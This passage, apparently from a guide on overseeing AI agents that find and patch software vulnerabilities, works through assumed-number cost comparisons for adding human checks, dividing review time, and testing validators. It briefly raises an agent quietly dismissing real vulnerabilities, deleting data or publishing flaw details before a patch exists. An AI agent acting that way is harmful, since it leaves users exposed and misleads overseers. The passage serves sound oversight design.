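The guide recommends starting with a short prompt, then moving to structured workflows, which break the work into set steps, for better results. GitHub's Taskflow Agent, for example, gives a model a series of small tasks, such as finding out who can start an automated job. A conventional scanner may report the job as vulnerable because it cannot recognise a rule that lets only maintainers start it. The model can recognise the rule and discard the alert. The workflow found real, exploitable vulnerabilities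 even with Claude Sonnet 3.5, now a very old model.

More structure does not always help. GitHub's security researchers found that long instructions could limit what their agents achieved (Zorz, 2026, *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*). A researcher still checks every report before it goes out. In a pilot, GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

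Some judgements should stay with people, however reliable the agent has been. Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026), in *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*, argue that only the people who bear a risk can rate it, because outsiders do not know how those people have set up the software or what data it can reach. An agent can show that the photo viewer crashes on a long caption, but a hospital that opens photos from strangers has to decide how urgently it needs the fix.

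### When a check is worth adding

None of this advice says how to divide limited time between stages. A simple comparison of costs can help. A check is worth adding if

*e* × *d* × *H* > *c* + *f*

Here *e* is the share of outputs reaching the check that are wrong, *d* is the share of those errors that the check catches, and *H* is the harm of a missed error. On the other side, *c* is the cost of checking one output and *f* is the average cost of false alarms per output. If the check wrongly flags a share *a* of good outputs and each false alarm costs *k*, then

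*f* = (1 − *e*) × *a* × *k*

All the costs have to be in the same unit, such as hours of work. *H* should leave out the cost of repairing the error, which the overseer bears even when the check catches it. If a later check would have caught the error anyway, *H* is only the extra cost of finding it late.

When several checks pass this test but there is not time for all of them, the overseer should start with the one that has the highest value of (*e* × *d* × *H* − *f*) per hour of review.

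### Dividing 60 hours of review

Suppose an agent dismisses 40 suspected vulnerabilities each week and writes 50 patches that stop the reported crash. An AI validator rejects some, and people then have 60 hours to recheck the dismissed reports or read the approved patches. All these numbers, and those in the table, are assumed.

| Assumed quantity | Dismissed report | Approved patch |
|---|---|---|
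| Time to check one | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Share of errors the reviewer catches | 80% | 60% |
| Harm of a missed error | 30 hours | 30 hours |
| Share of good outputs wrongly flagged | 5% | 10% |
| Cost of each false alarm | 4 hours | 3 hours |

Suppose also that 10% of the dismissed reports describe real vulnerabilities. Only the share of patches that are wrong before they reach the validator is based on a measurement. It is 40%, rounded from the 39% of Codex's crash-stopping patches that failed a later check on PatchBench, so 20 of the 50 patches are wrong.

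Rechecking a dismissed report prevents an average of 0.10 × 0.80 × 30 = 2.4 hours of harm. False alarms waste 0.90 × 0.05 × 4 = 0.18 hours, which leaves a benefit of about 2.2 hours for one hour of review.

The benefit of reading a patch depends on the validator. Suppose the validator approves every correct patch and rejects 75% of wrong ones if its errors are independent of the agent's, but only 25% if it tends to make the same mistakes as the agent.

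| | Independent validator | Validator shares the agent's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Approved patches that are wrong | 5 of 35 (14%) | 15 of 45 (33%) |
| Benefit per hour of reading patches | 1.2 hours | 2.9 hours |
| Benefit per hour of rechecking dismissals | 2.2 hours | 2.2 hours |
| Best use of 60 hours | Recheck all 40 dismissals and read 10 patches | Read 30 patches |

If the validator is independent of the agent, people should recheck all the dismissals first. If it shares the agent's errors, they should spend all their time on patches. Under these assumptions, the priority switches to patches when the validator catches fewer than about 48% of the wrong ones.

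An overseer who wrongly believed the validator was independent would keep rechecking dismissals, reducing the benefit of the 60 hours from 174 hours to 147. The weak validator does much more harm than this mistake. Even with the best allocation in each case, the remaining harm, including time lost to false alarms, is about 396 hours a week with shared errors and 158 with an independent validator. If the reviewers could make the validator independent by spending a whole week writing new tests for it, they would lose 174 hours of benefit that week and gain about 238 every week after.

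The allocation also depends on how much harm each error does, which is often the hardest number to estimate. If a wrong patch did 60 hours of harm and a missed vulnerability still did 30, people should read patches first, even with the independent validator.

The overseer would need several weeks to find out whether the validator shares the agent's errors, because checking ten patches a week would reveal an average of about one wrong patch if the validator were independent and two if it were not. Testing the validator on patches already known to be wrong would be faster. The overseer should also recheck a few dismissals at random, even when patches have priority, or nobody will notice if the agent starts dismissing more real vulnerabilities.

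The best way to divide reviewers' time will change as the pipeline does. *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), from CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source cloud software, describes how relieving a bottleneck at one stage moves it to the next. If the 50 patches became 200, the reviewers might have to stop checking the dismissals, even with an independent validator, because unread patches would hold up every release.

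### Faults that arise between stages

Outputs that each pass their own checks can still fail when combined. Suppose one patch makes the photo viewer reject captions longer than 100 characters, which is safe while each character takes one byte of memory. Another adds support for accented letters, which take two bytes each. Both pass their own tests, but after someone merges them, a caption of 100 accented letters takes 200 bytes and spills into neighbouring memory again.

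Jamieson and Skraaning's point about unpredictable behaviour applies to combining patches. Fifty patches to one program form 1,225 pairs, far too many to review one by one, and some faults appear only when three or more patches are combined. Testing the merged program as a whole is the practical alternative.

Because of this objection, stage-by-stage checks can't be the only safeguard in pipelines whose outputs change the same code or depend on the same settings. The objection matters much less if an agent sends separate reports to unrelated projects. Even in a closely connected pipeline, stage checks narrow down the possible causes when the combined test fails.

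### When review costs as much as the work

Wheeler repeats the argument of the 1Password study that judging a complex patch can take as much understanding as writing one. The point at which review stops paying is easy to calculate. Suppose a person takes *w* hours to write a patch and *r* hours to review one from an agent, and that a share *p* of the agent's patches are correct. If the person writes a new patch whenever the agent's is wrong, the average time is

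*r* + (1 − *p*) × *w*

This is less than *w* only if *r* is less than *p* × *w*. At the 26% rate from the 1Password study, a patch that takes ten hours to write would have to take less than 2.6 hours to review. At the 59% that Codex achieved on PatchBench, the limit would be 5.9 hours. The calculation assumes that the reviewer always judges correctly and learns nothing useful from a bad patch. In practice, a reviewer who has studied the flaw could write the replacement faster, which would raise the limit.

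The objection therefore holds against pipelines that produce complex patches with a low success rate. In those pipelines, the overseer should use the agent to find and demonstrate flaws and have people write the fixes. The objection is weak against small repairs. Wheeler notes that AI is especially good at fixes of one line or a few adjacent lines once it knows what needs fixing. A maintainer can often check those in minutes. Checking a finding can also take far less work than making it, because a reviewer can run the agent's proof of concept without repeating the search.

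### Records that go out of date

An overseer needs a recent error rate for each stage because models change quickly. *ISRG's Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), from the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group, describes the same improvement in AI vulnerability reports that curl's maintainers saw. A maintainer who still used a record from 2025 would throw away good reports. However, models still often misjudge severity, so the records for different parts of triage went out of date at different rates.

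Small pipelines are the least likely to produce enough results for a useful reliability estimate before the model changes. Suppose a company changes its model every 13 weeks and 60% of the agent's patches are correct. If people thoroughly check ten patches a week, they will have 130 results before the next change, enough to estimate the rate to within about 8 percentage points. If they check two a week, they will have 26 results and a margin of about 19 points.

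Aniszczyk and colleagues suggest using repeatable test prompts and tracking measures such as the number of false positives and triage time. A company could keep a set of its own past cases with known answers and run every new model on them before using it. If the cases are public, the new model may have seen the answers in training. When a pipeline has few private cases and its models change often, its overseer cannot set checks from past error rates and should instead review outputs according to the harm they could do.

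### One test at the end

A single test of the finished product can be cheaper than a check at every stage. Suppose a pipeline has six stages that each cost $1 to run and succeed 95% of the time, and that a perfect final test also costs $1. Rerunning the whole pipeline until the product passes would cost about $9.50 on average. With perfect checks at each stage and no final test, the overseer could repeat only the failed stages, but this would be cheaper only if each check cost less than about 50 cents.

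If each stage succeeded only 80% of the time, rerunning everything would take an average of 26.7 units, and stage checks would take fewer units overall if each took less than about 2.6. Both calculations assume that failures are independent, so another attempt has the same chance of success as the first.

A final test is better than checking each stage when the stages are reliable, another attempt takes little effort and the test is decisive. Formal mathematics comes close to meeting these conditions. If a computer can check a complete proof, nobody has to approve the ideas that led to it, though someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant.

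Security pipelines rarely have such a test. *AI and the Software Vulnerability Lifecycle*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that defenders test a fix by trying to exploit the flaw, but a patch can block one attack and leave the flaw open, as many did on PatchBench. A final test also comes too late if an agent can do lasting harm along the way, for example by deleting data or publishing the details of a flaw before a patch exists.
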